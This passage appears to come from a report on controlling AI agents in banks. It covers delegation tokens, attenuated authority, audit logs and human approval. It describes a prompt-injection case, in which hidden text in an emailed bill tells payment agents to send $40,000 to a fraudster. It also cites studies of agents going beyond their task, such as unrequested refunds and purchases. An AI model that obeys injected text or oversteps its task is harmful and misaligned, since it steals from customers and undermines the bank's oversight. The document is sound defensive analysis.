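| Add a payee; send a payment | Pay a fraudster's account | The payments agent can never add payees |
| Prepare a payment; approve it | Send money without a check | The agent prepares it; the customer or an employee approves it |
| Close a money-laundering alert; release the held payment | Let criminal money through unnoticed | The compliance agent can only propose closing the alert; an employee releases the payment |
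| Place orders; change trading limits | Trade beyond the bank's limits | The trading agent can never change limits |
| Review access; grant access | Expand its own permissions | An agent may flag unusual access; security staff grant it |

Miller's list of AI uses from community banks includes an agent that looks for unusual patterns in access data and helps set up users' access, with security staff approving exceptions. If such an agent could approve routine requests by itself, it might be able to give itself or another agent more authority, so it would need strict limits on whose access it could change.

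Two agents with separate logins but the same model would pass this test without adding much protection, so the table needs an extra rule for agents. If an agent performs one of the conflicting duties, a person or a program with fixed rules should perform the other.

A developer who can rewrite the instructions of both the agent that prepares payments and the agent that checks them may effectively control both duties, even if she has no access to the payment system. Northmere's table should therefore also include the right to change an agent.

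### How the controls worked at one lender

*Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu, 2026) describes what happened when an unnamed lender gave agents access to its live systems. The paper was written by the consultants who deployed the agents, which checked applicants' identities for a US consumer credit product.

An orchestrator directed four agents that verified identity documents, retrieved credit bureau data, checked which policy applied to bank transfers and decided whether an applicant needed further identity checks. Previously, staff and rules-based software handled about 100 cases a day, and a typical case took two or three days. With the agents, about four in five cases finished on the same day, and staff completed the rest within a week.

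At first, the agents ran on service accounts whose permissions "far exceeded what any single agent task required". The lender's access system was built for employees with defined jobs and could not restrict a credential to one agent's task. Access reviews then found permissions that no role justified. The reviewers were concerned that the agents could do more than an identity check required, although they had not caught an agent misusing a tool.

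The lender also had trouble reconstructing decisions. The tools' logs didn't include the applicant's case number, so an auditor couldn't reliably trace a rejection to the documents and policies behind it. The team fixed this by adding the case number to every tool call, which meant changing and retesting every tool.

In another failure, the agents followed an outdated policy. The compliance team had dropped an extra identity check for applicants above a certain credit score, but the agents kept applying it because a reviewer had not yet approved the new policy for their use. Internal audit found the mistake, which the agents' own monitoring had missed. Guda and colleagues blame the delay on the approval step, but elsewhere they describe that step as part of the fix, so the order of events is unclear.

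This is a retrospective account by people who worked on the system, and the audit records are confidential. It doesn't give the number of accounts with excessive access or of permissions without a justification. It also doesn't compare the agents with the lender's other software, which may have had the same problem. The account shows that this failure can happen at a regulated lender and gives a plausible reason for it, but it can't show how common the failure is. The same people have published software that demonstrates their proposed controls, but it runs on invented data, so it can't confirm what happened at the lender.

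The Cloud Security Alliance's two surveys cover many more firms, and their results are consistent with the lender's experience. But they measure people's worries about agents' permissions and their confidence in managing agents' identities, not the permissions agents hold. A security vendor was also involved in each survey, so neither is fully independent.

A bank could get better evidence from its own logs. If an agent held 60 permissions and used 12 in the past 90 days, 80% of its permissions went unused. Some of these may be for rare emergencies, so the figure could overstate the excess. But if the bank calculated the same figure for its clerks and conventional programs, it could see whether agents leave a larger share of their permissions unused.

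### Did the controls fail, or did the lender fail to use them?

Defenders of existing controls can reply that the lender didn't apply them. Least privilege already forbids giving a program far more access than it needs. The access reviews worked, since they found the excess, and so did internal audit, which found the outdated policy. If a bank gave a new clerk the keys to every branch, most people would call the bank careless and wouldn't conclude that it needed a new kind of control.

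This reply is right about much of the evidence. The lender could have designed narrower roles before launch and refused any permission that lacked a reason. Northmere's measures (an owner, expiry dates and separate logins) would prevent many of the same mistakes without requiring a new kind of control.

The reply is weaker on the cause that Guda and colleagues identify. Suppose Northmere gives its payments agent the narrowest role it can. The agent serves every customer at some point, so its role has to let it read any customer's balance. But while it prepares one customer's payment to her builder, it needs to read only her balance. A role covers a whole job, so applying it more strictly won't limit the agent to its current task.

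Roles for clerks and conventional programs have the same gap, but a clerk's fear of dismissal and a program's fixed code help fill it. An agent has neither, so the bank needs another safeguard, such as a limit set for each task. The software around Northmere's customer-service agent, not the agent's role, already sets such a limit by attaching the logged-in customer's number to each request.

Reviews may also come too late. An agent that makes a transfer every ten seconds makes 8,640 a day, or about 1.5 million in six months. If a model update changes its behaviour the day after a review, many transfers can go wrong before the next one. The bank can review access more often and after every change, but an owner who has to approve fifty reviews a week will probably stop reading them.

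Some supporters of existing frameworks accept much of this. JPMorgan Chase says agents are "not merely non-human service accounts executing static instructions". It argues that a bank must also decide which action an agent may take, in what circumstances and under whose authority. It suggests checking these permissions when the agent acts if the agent is riskier or more autonomous. KeyBank supports the Board's broad principles but asked for case studies on how to define agents' permissions and when a person should step in, which suggests that practice is far from settled.

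JPMorgan describes these checks as a development of its existing framework, and in one sense they are, since the same departments could run them and the head of payments could remain accountable. But if adapting a framework can include checking every action as it happens, the claim that existing frameworks are enough is little help to a bank deciding which controls it needs. The case for existing controls is strongest on who should govern agents, and much weaker on whether a role and a periodic review can limit what agents do.

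## The case for checking authority at every task and delegation

The gap between what an agent's role permits and what its current task requires widens when agents pass work to each other. If Northmere's payment system checks only the payments agent's role, a customer-service agent that can't send money itself can in practice do anything the payments agent can by passing it work. Nobody granted the customer-service agent that power, so a manager reviewing its permissions wouldn't see it listed.

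Some researchers therefore want organisations to work out an agent's authority again for every action, based on the whole chain of people and agents behind the request. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, argues that conventional access systems can't do this as they stand because they check each request separately against one identity, usually the latest caller's. They keep no memory of the caller's earlier actions and can only allow or deny a request.

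### The confused deputy

The underlying problem is much older than AI agents. In 1988 the programmer Norm Hardy described a company whose customers could run its compiler, a program that translates code, and name a file to receive the debugging output. The compiler also had permission to write to one of the company's own directories because it kept usage statistics there, and the same directory held the billing records. One customer gave the name of the billing file, and the compiler overwrote the bills.

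The customer had no right to write to the billing file, but the compiler did, and the operating system could not tell whether the compiler was acting for the company or the customer. Hardy called such a program a confused deputy, meaning one with wide powers that someone with narrower powers can get it to misuse. A tighter role that let the compiler write only to the statistics file in that directory would have protected the bills, but a customer could still have overwritten the statistics.

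*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a proposal from Google DeepMind, applies the idea to AI agents. An outsider, or text in a document, can trick an agent into misusing valid credentials. Agents are probably easier to confuse than Hardy's compiler. His customer had to supply the right file name, whereas an agent takes requests in ordinary language and may find them in anything it reads.

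### Recording who acts for whom

Impersonation hides the information a system would need to spot a confused deputy. Delegation keeps the identities of both the agent and whoever it acts for, and a common internet standard already has a way to record them.

The standard, RFC 8693, was published in 2020 and extends OAuth, which lets a program use someone's account without knowing the password. Under OAuth, the program gets an access token with an expiry time and a scope, which defines what the program may do. RFC 8693 lets the program exchange one token for another before it calls the next service. An agent acting for a customer can present a subject token for the customer and an actor token for itself. If the server that issues tokens approves a delegation, the new token names the customer as the subject and the agent as the actor. In an impersonation, the new token has no actor field.

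The payments agent can then make its own token exchange. The new token can name the payments agent as the current actor, with the customer-service agent nested inside as an earlier one. These nested fields can represent the chain of delegation, although Tallam writes that token exchange does not natively do so.

The standard's main weakness is in how systems use the chain. Under RFC 8693, the receiving system should base its decision on the subject and the current actor, and treat earlier actors as information only. The standard also doesn't require each new token to be narrower than the last. The bank's token server sets the scope, so a careless configuration could give the payments agent more authority than the customer-service agent had. The last agent in the chain could therefore have enough authority to empty the account, even if Northmere has a complete record of each handoff.

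### Calculating effective authority

To prevent this, the bank can apply attenuation, so that authority never grows along the chain. Tallam defines an agent's effective authority as the intersection of all the permissions in its chain, meaning only what every link allows. For a bank, that becomes:

effective authority = customer's ∩ employee's ∩ each agent's ∩ what the task needs

Suppose a customer phones Northmere to ask it to pay a $180 electricity bill and emails a copy of the bill. An employee gives the job to the customer-service agent, which calls the payments agent. Northmere has not yet narrowed the payments agent's role, so that agent still runs on an old service account with far too much access. The example leaves out the approvals Northmere would normally require, to show what the permissions alone would allow.

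| Link | Accounts | Payees | Limit per payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | Her own | Anyone | $5,000 |
| Employee | Any customer's | Saved payees | $1,000 |
| Customer-service agent | The current customer's | Saved payees | $500 |
| Payments agent's service account | Any | Anyone | $50,000 |
| The task | Her current account | The electricity company | $180, once |

Suppose an emailed bill contains hidden text telling a bank's customer-service and payments agents to send $40,000 to a fraudster, and they obey. If the payment system checks only the payments agent's service account, the customer-service agent is in effect working under the payments agent's identity. The payment goes through, and the money could come from any customer's account.

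Having the agents borrow a person's login would reduce the damage without solving the problem. If they used the customer's login, the fraudster could take up to $5,000 at a time from her accounts. If they used the employee's, the limit would be $1,000, but every customer's account would be exposed. In both cases, the log would record the theft under the name of someone who had done nothing wrong.

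With attenuated delegation, the agents can pay at most $180, the smallest of the five limits. They can pay only once, from one account, to the electricity company. The payment system rejects the $40,000 request because both the amount and the payee are wrong. The $50,000 service account no longer matters, because adding a powerful agent to the chain can't increase what the chain may do.

The task limit matters most here. If Northmere checked only which permissions the people and agents had in common, it would allow a payment of up to $500, almost three times the bill, to any of the customer's saved payees.

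A deputy sometimes needs to do things its caller can't, which the formula doesn't allow. Tallam argues that attenuation removes the confused deputy problem because the deputy can never do more than its caller. But Hardy's compiler had a good reason to write statistics that the customer couldn't write. Similarly, a customer has no right to credit her own account, so if she asks for a $25 refund, the intersection of her authority with the agent's doesn't include permission to issue it. The payments agent may also need to check a sanctions list that she isn't allowed to read.

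The bank can deal with this by starting a different chain for those actions. The authority for a refund comes from the employee or the business unit, and the agent can use it only if the customer has requested a refund. Tallam's example of a customer-support agent starts with the company's representative, whose authority limits the refunds. This seems right, but someone has to decide where each kind of authority begins. If Northmere gets this wrong, the agent will have too much power or too little to do its job.

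### Expiry and cancellation

An agent's authority to pay a $180 bill should not last until the next access review. In Tallam's design, every permission has an expiry time, and an agent that passes it on can shorten that time but not extend it. The design doesn't allow open-ended delegations, so a long job needs regular renewals, each with its own record.

Suppose the customer's authority for the bill lasts from 10:00 to 10:10. At 10:02 the customer-service agent delegates the job to the payments agent until 10:05. If the payments agent tries to pay at 10:06, the policy check removes the expired permission, leaving nothing in the intersection. The customer-service agent could renew the delegation, but only until 10:10.

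The bank can also cancel authority early, and if it stores delegations as links in a central database, it can do so without tracking down every agent that received part of the job. When the employee cancels the job at 10:03, Northmere deletes the link between her and the customer-service agent. The link from the customer-service agent to the payments agent still exists, but it no longer leads back to anyone with authority, so the next request fails.

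Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, prove that under their design an agent keeps access only while a person still has that access, a valid chain runs from that person to the agent, and there is an active session in the right part of the organisation.

The two designs differ when an employee's permissions change. Tallam's chain records what each person or agent could do at the moment of delegation. If Northmere suspended the employee at 10:03, the chain would still contain her $1,000 limit until it expired. Ibrahim and Li's system looks up the person's current permissions for each request, so the suspension would take effect at once, which is safer for a bank. But Tallam's chain contains everything needed to verify it, which could be useful when the agents belong to different companies.

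Tomašev and colleagues also propose cancelling permissions automatically. If monitoring software found suspicious behaviour, it would invalidate the active tokens of every agent in the chain. This works only if the receiving system checks whether a token has been cancelled. Some systems check only the token's signature and expiry time, so a bank that uses them needs tokens that last minutes instead of hours. Cancelling a token also doesn't reverse a payment that the bank has already sent.

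### One payment, step by step

The agent's model doesn't take part in any of these decisions. For the electricity bill, the check would work roughly like this:

1. The model produces a structured request to pay $180 to the electricity company. The software around the model attaches the delegation chain. In Tallam's design, each person or agent signs the link it creates, so the payments agent can't change $180 to $1,800 without making the signature invalid.
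2. A separate policy service removes expired permissions and calculates the intersection. It compares the result with the account, payee and amount in the request, then applies any rules about what the agent did earlier in the session. The service follows fixed rules, so an auditor can run the same request again and get the same answer.
3. A gateway in front of the payment tool carries out the decision. The agent has no credential for the payment system and no other route to it.
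4. The system writes a log entry with the request, the chain, the decision and the outcome.

The policy service refuses only actions outside the agent's authority. It doesn't process the bill, so the hidden text can't affect its decisions, but it doesn't detect that text either.

The service can give more useful answers than yes or no. Tallam lists six: pause the action, send it to a person, reduce the agent's permissions, change the request, wait for a condition, or undo earlier steps. If the payments agent asked for a customer's full account number, the service could replace the number with a reference that is useless outside the bank. A completed payment may be impossible to undo, so Tallam requires a person's approval before an agent sends one.

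### An audit trail for the whole chain

If Northmere's log records only that the payments agent paid $180 at 10:04, an investigator can't tell who initiated the payment. A useful entry would also identify the customer, the employee and the customer-service agent, and include the limit that applied at each delegation. Tallam adds the policy rule behind the decision, confirmation that the tools enforced it, and identifiers that connect the entry to related ones.

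Those identifiers are especially useful when a record is missing. Northmere's payments team might delete its logs after two years while the customer-service team keeps its own for seven. If a customer-service entry refers to a deleted payment record, the auditor at least knows that the record existed. Without the reference, the auditor couldn't distinguish a missing record from an action that never happened. The lender in the previous section had a simpler version of this problem when its tools' logs lacked case numbers.

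An auditor also needs to know whether anyone has altered the log. A common method is to include in each entry a fingerprint calculated from the previous entry's contents, so that deleting an entry breaks the sequence. Tallam tested this in 2,000 trials, each deleting one random entry from a log. The method caught 88.2% of the deletions. It missed the rest because the deleted entry was the last one, so no later entry referred to it. With a separate signed record of the latest fingerprint, the method caught all 2,000. Without that record, it may catch a smaller share of real deletions, since someone covering up a theft would often want to delete the most recent entry.

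Records get harder to collect when an agent passes work to another company. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that each agent check the work of the agent it hired and pass a signed report back up the chain. Northmere would then rely on its vendor to check a subcontractor with which Northmere has no contract. They also propose "liability firebreaks", points in a long chain where an agent must either accept responsibility for everything that happens further down or stop and ask a person for fresh authority. An AI agent can't pay compensation, so in practice the firm behind it would have to accept responsibility.

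### What the three designs prove and test

The three works agree that authority should shrink as agents pass it on, but they offer very different kinds of evidence.

| Design | What it proves | What it tests | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ibrahim and Li | An agent's access always leads back to a person who has the same access | Speed, on invented data | A general rule for narrowing each handover |
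| Tallam | Nothing formally; it argues for four properties | The core policy software, with simulated agents and tools | Performance in a complete system |
| Tomašev and colleagues | Nothing | Nothing | Almost all of the implementation |

Ibrahim and Li, who work at Huawei, represent permissions as a network of relationships, such as "this employee may view this folder" and "this employee has delegated to this agent". Their method adds agents to an organisation's existing rules without rewriting those rules. They prove that, under stated conditions, adding agents doesn't change what any person can do. They also prove that an agent gets access only through a valid chain of delegation that starts with a person who has that access.

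The proof covers only the rules, not a whole bank, and assumes that every tool checks them. It also doesn't show that the payments agent would get less authority than the customer-service agent. Ibrahim and Li allow conditions on a delegation, which could include a $180 limit, but they leave a general theory of narrowing authority for future work.

Their published check also seems to have a gap that would matter to a bank. It tests whether an agent may open a record, but doesn't take into account which customer the agent is working for. If the payments agent has active jobs for two customers, both of whom have delegated to it, the check could let it open the first customer's account while it works for the second. Northmere could avoid this by creating a new agent identity for each job, but that would create a very large number of identities. Tallam's calculation doesn't have this problem,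 because it starts from the chain for a particular action, and the first customer isn't in the second customer's chain.

Tallam, who works at Kamiwaza, a company that sells AI software to businesses, tested a small version of the policy software. In 5,000 randomly generated chains, the software calculated the correct intersection every time. It also rejected all 5,000 attempts to pass on a permission that the delegator didn't have. These results show that the code follows the formula, but not that the formula would stop real attacks. Tallam says that a full test with live agents still has to be done.

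Tomašev and colleagues report no experiments, but they cover questions that the other two mostly leave out, such as how an agent should choose which other agent to trust. They would allow standing permissions for low-stakes, reversible work. For high-stakes work, an agent would get permission just before it acts and lose it when the task ends. They would also restrict which permissions an agent may pass on, because an agent that can make a payment safely may be a poor judge of whether another agent can.

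One proposal is to give agents with a good reputation more freedom and set lower transaction limits for the rest. This is less convincing for a bank, because an agent could build a reputation by accepting only easy tasks, as the proposal's proponents recognise. A model update could also make a good reputation worthless, just as it would make a completed probation period worthless.

### What agent protocols provide

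Banks are unlikely to build all of this from scratch. Two common protocols already connect agents to tools and to each other, but neither calculates effective authority.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024, standardises how an agent calls a tool. Its optional authorisation rules use OAuth 2.1 and apply to tools that the agent reaches over the web. A tool on the same machine usually gets its credentials locally. The June 2025 version forbids a tool's server from accepting a token meant for another service or forwarding the token it receives. This blocks one way of creating a confused deputy. However, Ibrahim and Li point out that the content of an OAuth token stays fixed once issued, and that a chain of agents needs a series of nested tokens.

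Tomašev and colleagues criticise MCP for giving a caller full use of a tool, with no built-in way to restrict the caller to reading, for example. This is a little harsh, because a developer can define separate OAuth scopes for reading and writing. But MCP doesn't require this, and a typical scope would let the agent make payments without limiting it to paying $180 to one electricity company.

Google's Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) standardises how agents find each other and hand over tasks. Each agent publishes a card that lists its skills and the login methods it accepts. The agent that receives a request decides what the caller may do. According to Tomašev and colleagues, A2A has no standard place for a chain of signatures, and a task counts as complete once an agent marks it so, without further verification.

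A newer payments protocol, AP2, comes closer to fitting the electricity bill example. It uses signed mandates that authorise an agent to spend money on someone's behalf and can set a maximum amount. Northmere would still need its own rules for everything else the agents do, such as reading files.

Tomašev and colleagues suggest adding tokens that any holder can restrict further but nobody can widen, an idea based on macaroons, a type of credential described in 2014. The customer-service agent could add "only the electricity company" to its token before handing it over, and the payments agent could not remove that restriction. Until a protocol requires something like this, a bank can follow MCP and A2A correctly and still connect its agents to a $50,000 service account.

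### Objections and replies

The most obvious objection is the work involved. If Northmere handles 200 kinds of request and each uses four tools, staff might have to write and maintain 800 task limits. When a limit is too tight, the agent fails at legitimate work, and staff will be tempted to loosen the limit until the complaints stop. Tallam accepts that no current policy language can express everything the design needs. Such a language would also have to be simple enough for security staff to write and precise enough for software to check, and nobody yet knows how to design one that meets all these requirements.

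Supporters can reply that most limits don't need a separate rule. For example, Northmere's payment form already contains the account, payee and amount, so software can turn them into a limit automatically. Ibrahim and Li's method reuses people's existing permissions. A bank can also start with the tools that move money. Tomašev and colleagues themselves say that careful delegation may not be worthwhile for short, predictable, low-stakes tasks.

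This reply works well for payments but much less well for investigations. When the compliance agent starts on a money-laundering alert, nobody knows which accounts it will need, because that depends on where the money went. Northmere could limit it to accounts within two transfers of the customer. But if each account has dealt with 20 others, that limit can still allow access to about 400 accounts, and it may exclude the one the agent needs if the launderer used three transfers.

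The task limit also has to come from a source the agent can't influence. If the customer-service agent read the emailed bill and filled in the payment form, the hidden text could change the payee and the amount before the policy service received them. If the fraudster was already a saved payee, the service would then calculate the intersection correctly and still approve a theft of up to $500, the most the customer-service agent may request. Northmere should therefore take the details from something the customer has confirmed in its app, or from the employee who spoke to her, because the calculation is only as reliable as those details.

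Delay is a weaker objection. Ibrahim and Li timed their system on invented data modelled on Google Drive and Slack, with up to 1,000 users and nearly 800,000 relationships. In the largest test, adding agents raised the median check time from 5.3 to 6.8 milliseconds. The average roughly doubled, so some checks were much slower. Tallam's software took 5 to 15 microseconds on average, but it ran as a single program with 32 rules and didn't search a large database, so the two results aren't comparable.

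Tallam estimates that an agent's action takes from 100 milliseconds to several seconds, mostly because of the model and the tools. Ten checks of 7 milliseconds would add 70 milliseconds to a job, which a customer paying a bill wouldn't notice. Issuing short-lived credentials can add tens of milliseconds more. These delays could matter to a trading firm that competes on speed, but such a firm wouldn't put a language model in the part of its system where speed is critical.

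The bigger operational risk is that the policy service fails. Tallam's design blocks any action that the service hasn't approved, so an outage would stop every agent in the bank. That is the right default for payments, but Northmere would need a backup service and staff who could do the urgent work. An attacker who took over the service would control every decision. Tallam calls this catastrophic and relies on the signed log to expose decisions that don't match the rules, but the money might be gone by the time the log exposes them.

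Banks' older systems are a harder problem. The core system that holds a bank's accounts may be decades old and may accept only a service account and a password, so it can't read a delegation chain. The usual solution is a gateway that checks the chain and then logs in to the core system with the old service account. Northmere could use such a gateway for the electricity bill without changing the core system.

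But the $50,000 account still exists, and the gateway is now the deputy that uses it. A flaw in the gateway would expose everything the account can reach. The core system's log would also show only the gateway's login, so Northmere would need to put a reference number on each payment to match it with the full record. And the gateway offers no protection if an agent can bypass it, for example through a folder where the core system collects payment files overnight.

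Tallam's design needs even more from the agent software. Ideally, the policy service would examine an agent's plan before the first step, then check the documents it retrieves, the tools it selects and the details of each request. Nearly all agent software allows a check when the agent calls a tool, but little of it allows one when the agent makes its plan. A bank that buys its agents may therefore get only the check at the tool call. That check matters most for a single payment, but it comes too late to catch a bad plan whose early steps each look harmless.

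Finally, an agent can take a permitted action for the wrong reason. Tallam acknowledges that the design keeps an agent within its authority but does not prevent it from making poor decisions there.

Some rules can address part of this problem. Northmere could stop an agent that has read confidential files from sending anything outside the bank for the rest of the session. It could also require approval based on what an action does rather than which tool the agent uses. If the rule covers anything that gives a customer money, an agent can't avoid a refund limit by issuing several credits. But if every such action needs approval, so does a $5 refund. To let small refunds through without approval, the bank would have to keep a running total across all tools and sessions. Rules about one session also don't stop separate chains from combining information that each is allowed to use.

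All these rules depend on someone having anticipated the misuse. Suppose the electricity bill was genuine, but the customer had paid it the day before. A second payment of $180 would come from the right account, go to the right company and be within every limit in the chain. The policy service would approve it unless someone had written a rule about duplicates, though an employee who glanced at the account would probably have asked the customer about it.

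## The case for human approval, and for automated monitoring where people cannot keep up

The main argument for human approval is that access limits define what an agent may do, but someone still has to judge whether it should. The duplicate electricity payment, for example, would pass every check on the agents' authority, though an employee might stop it. On this view, consequential or irreversible actions should wait for a person's approval, however carefully the bank has limited the agent's access.

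Human approval has broad support. CNA reported that the Financial Stability Board wants the level of risk to determine when approval is required. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that the major agent platforms have independently built ways for an agent to pause before a consequential action and resume only after a recorded decision. JPMorgan Chase calls human review an important safeguard for irreversible or high-impact actions, but adds that it may have practical limits when many agents work together.

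Approval takes time, so a bank has to choose where to use it. In purely financial terms, a review is worthwhile if:

chance the action is wrong × unrecoverable loss × chance the reviewer notices > cost of the review

Suppose a three-minute review costs Northmere $3, and 1% of payments to new payees are wrong. If reviewers notice half of the wrong payments, reviewing a $2,000 payment saves $10 on average. If they notice only one in ten, it saves $2, which is less than the review costs. Reviewing a $25 refund would save only about 12 cents, even if reviewers noticed half of the errors. Legal duties and harm to customers can justify a review that loses money, but its benefit still depends heavily on whether reviewers notice mistakes.

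### Which actions should wait

Northmere's customers already confirm their own payments. That doesn't protect a customer who has been tricked into paying a fraudster, because she will confirm the payment. The bank could therefore have an employee approve payments that meet the triggers suggested earlier (above $1,000, to a new payee or impossible to recall), along with any action that meets one of these conditions:

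- It takes the customer's total payments for the day above $1,000.
- It pays someone whose details changed in the past week.
- It could seriously harm the customer, for example by leaving her account nearly empty just before her rent is due.
- It isn't a normal step in the job that the agent received.

The software around the agent should apply these triggers, so that the agent doesn't decide when it needs supervision.

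The last condition covers cases that permissions miss. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, reports that agents can stay within their permissions but go beyond the task. Suppose a customer asks Northmere's customer-service agent to explain a $15 fee, and the agent refunds it. The agent is allowed to make small refunds, but nobody asked for one. Northmere could list the usual steps for each type of job and hold any other step, although this works better for routine requests than for investigations.

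"Serious harm" is the hardest condition to apply consistently. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, had a language model label 125 actions by coding agents while playing three reviewers with different attitudes to risk. The pragmatic reviewer considered 87 of the actions safe, and the cautious one only 45. These were simulated reviewers judging deliberately difficult cases, so the results are weak evidence about bank staff. But two employees could easily disagree about what "serious harm" means, and a rule about the balance left before a known rent payment would leave less room for disagreement.

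### What the approver needs to see

An approval is useful only if the reviewer understands the action. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with AI agents and computer files. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had set the agent to run without asking, and in 31 the approval request was uninformative (some reports involved both). A typical request showed the command but not what it would do to the user's files.

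The equivalent in a bank would be a screen that shows an employee only "payment 48213" to approve. A better screen would show that the customer is paying $180 to the electricity company, that she paid it the same amount yesterday, and that the bank can recall the payment until 4 p.m. *Let the Agent Do It?* also recommends showing whether an action is recoverable, but warns that more transparency does not always make oversight easier. An employee could miss the line about yesterday's payment among forty lines of the agent's reasoning.

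Sometimes the action itself doesn't contain the information an approver needs. The approver of the electricity payment, for example, needs the account history as well as the bill. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) argues that this is a new problem for approval, in addition to the familiar one that people click through permission screens without reading them. It also cites research showing that the action a user approves can differ from the one the software carries out. Northmere should therefore attach each approval to an exact payee and amount, and require a new approval if either changes.

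### Approval, intervention and shutdown

The OCC's distinction between people in the loop and on the loop matters most when nobody responds. If a person in the loop has to approve an action, it doesn't happen until they do, which suits a $2,000 payment to a new payee. If staff are on the loop and intervene only by exception, the agent carries on without them, which suits small refunds that a supervisor can sample later in the day. Shutdown is mainly for cases where the bank no longer trusts the agent.

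A bank can let employees edit an agent's proposed action as well as approve or reject it. Amazon's Bedrock Agents, a service for building agents, can ask a user to confirm an action or return control to the user, who may change the details before it goes ahead. An employee at Northmere could use the second option to correct a payment reference without sending the job back to the agent.

Human approval can be too slow for trading. If the price moves while an order waits three minutes for review, the trader may approve a worse trade than the agent proposed. A bank could give each approval a price limit and an expiry time, so that an order approved at $50 a share cannot execute at $53. When trades happen too quickly for a person to approve, the bank has to rely on limits set in advance and on the ability to halt trading.

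A person could also approve a whole plan before the agent starts work. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, reject its plans 39% of the time but approve 97% of its requests to take individual actions, according to the software site Hyrax. Hyrax concludes that developers read plans carefully and click through individual requests. That is plausible, but a plan also contains more to disagree with, and a developer may reject one because she wants a different design. For Northmere, approving a plan to investigate an alert might replace twenty approvals to open individual files. Northmere would still need to check the agent's actions against the plan.

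### Do reviewers notice mistakes?

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a computer's output and discount evidence against it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions from an AI system. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if the correction took extra effort or if they had a favourable view of AI. Many approval screens also make correction take extra effort, since a reviewer can approve an action with one click but must write an explanation to reject it.

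The closest evidence from finance comes from *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024), an experiment with 1,411 professionals recruited in Italy and Germany in 2023, about half from banking and half from human resources. Each participant chose between applicants in 12 pairs. Some had no AI advice, some had advice from a "fair" system that ignored gender and nationality, and others had advice from a "generic" system that used both. The researchers told participants which system they had, and warned users of the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. Participants were still equally likely to follow either system's advice.

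The European Commission concluded in a January 2025 EU Policy Lab summary that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination. But the participants may have noticed the bias and followed the generic system anyway out of financial interest. The bankers earned more if their chosen borrower repaid more, and the generic system was more accurate in the researchers' tests. In interviews, participants also put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness when the two conflicted. Northmere should expect reviewers to favour clearing payments if it pays them by the number they clear.

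Whereas the earlier experiment tested recommendations, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested approval of an agent's actions. Its 113 participants, all Americans from outside the software industry, supervised a simulated assistant through a day of emails, travel and purchases. Seven of the 18 actions the assistant attempted went beyond the assigned task, such as reading recent bank transactions or buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

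The 34 participants who had to approve every action approved 40.3% of actions outside the task. Most let the assistant phone the airport, which is arguably just helpful. Without that action, the figure falls to about 32%. Long hours can't explain these approvals, because participants saw at most 18 requests in a session of about 11 minutes. They also had no real money at stake, and might have been more careful with their own accounts.

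A second group wrote standing rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money. They chose "ask" for 81% of the rules, then approved 66.8% of the out-of-task actions that the assistant asked about. The comparison with the first group is imperfect because Yan assigned some of the second group separately rather than at random, and their rules determined which requests they saw. Still, the result is a reason for banks to block actions an agent should never take, rather than leave every difficult question about its authority to human approval.

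Anthropic says in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that a 97% approval rate suggests manual review can become habitual, though it accepts that most of the requests are probably for safe, routine commands. In a test it ran, 1,053 paid testers each received a request to run a dangerous command during a coding session. Hyrax reports that only 143 (13.6%) caught it. The detection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

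Anthropic was promoting the automated reviewer, and the testers would not have to repair the systems if something went wrong. A payments officer who could lose her job over a mistake might do better than they did.

Some research supports that hope. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Those four all involved experts doing tasks that resembled their real work. Many of the nine used online workers with no knowledge of the subject and no stake in the result. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared a sample from the US Military Academy at West Point with the general public on an identification task. When the AI gave wrong advice on an easy case, the West Point group's odds of following it were about 60% lower, after adjusting for differences such as age and trust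 in AI. The estimate is imprecise, and something other than military training could explain the difference.

None of these studies observed bank employees approving an agent's payments or closing its money-laundering alerts. The evidence suggests that attentive experts can catch some errors, and that long queues of routine requests make them much less likely to do so. It doesn't provide a catch rate that Northmere could use in its calculations.

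### How much work approval creates

Suppose Northmere's agents take 40,000 actions a day, mostly record lookups, and the triggers send 2% of those actions to an employee. Each review takes three minutes.

40,000 × 0.02 = 800 reviews

800 × 3 minutes = 2,400 minutes = 40 hours

If an employee can concentrate on reviews for six hours a day, Northmere needs seven reviewers, each handling about 114 cases a day. If a quarter of the requests arrive in one hour, it needs ten people working without a break to clear them within the hour. Widening the triggers to 5% of actions would raise the total review time to 100 hours a day.

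The easiest way to reduce this workload is to review each case less carefully. At 30 seconds a case, the same 800 reviews would take less than seven hours, and the records would still show that an employee had approved every one.

Harmful actions are also rare, which makes it harder for reviewers to concentrate. If four of the 40,000 actions are harmful and the triggers select three of them, each reviewer sees a harmful action about once every two working days. Because the other 250 or so cases are harmless, she learns that approval is nearly always the right answer.

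In Turan's simulation of reviewer fatigue, a person catches every dangerous action up to a fixed number of reviews, then becomes two percentage points less reliable with each further review, down to a minimum of 20%. When reliability started to fall after 50 reviews, sending every action for review let through 39% of the dangerous ones. Sending 72% of actions let through only 22% of the dangerous ones, even though some of those never reached the reviewer.

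This result follows from the model's assumptions, and Turan didn't fit the reviewer's decline to data on real people. Turan also excludes work such as detecting bank fraud, where the bank eventually learns the truth and can compare its reviewers with its software. Later evidence would help Northmere measure its reviewers, but it wouldn't make the 114th case of the day less tiring. Still, it seems right that adding requests can make a bank less safe if they take attention from the requests that matter.

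### Keeping review effective

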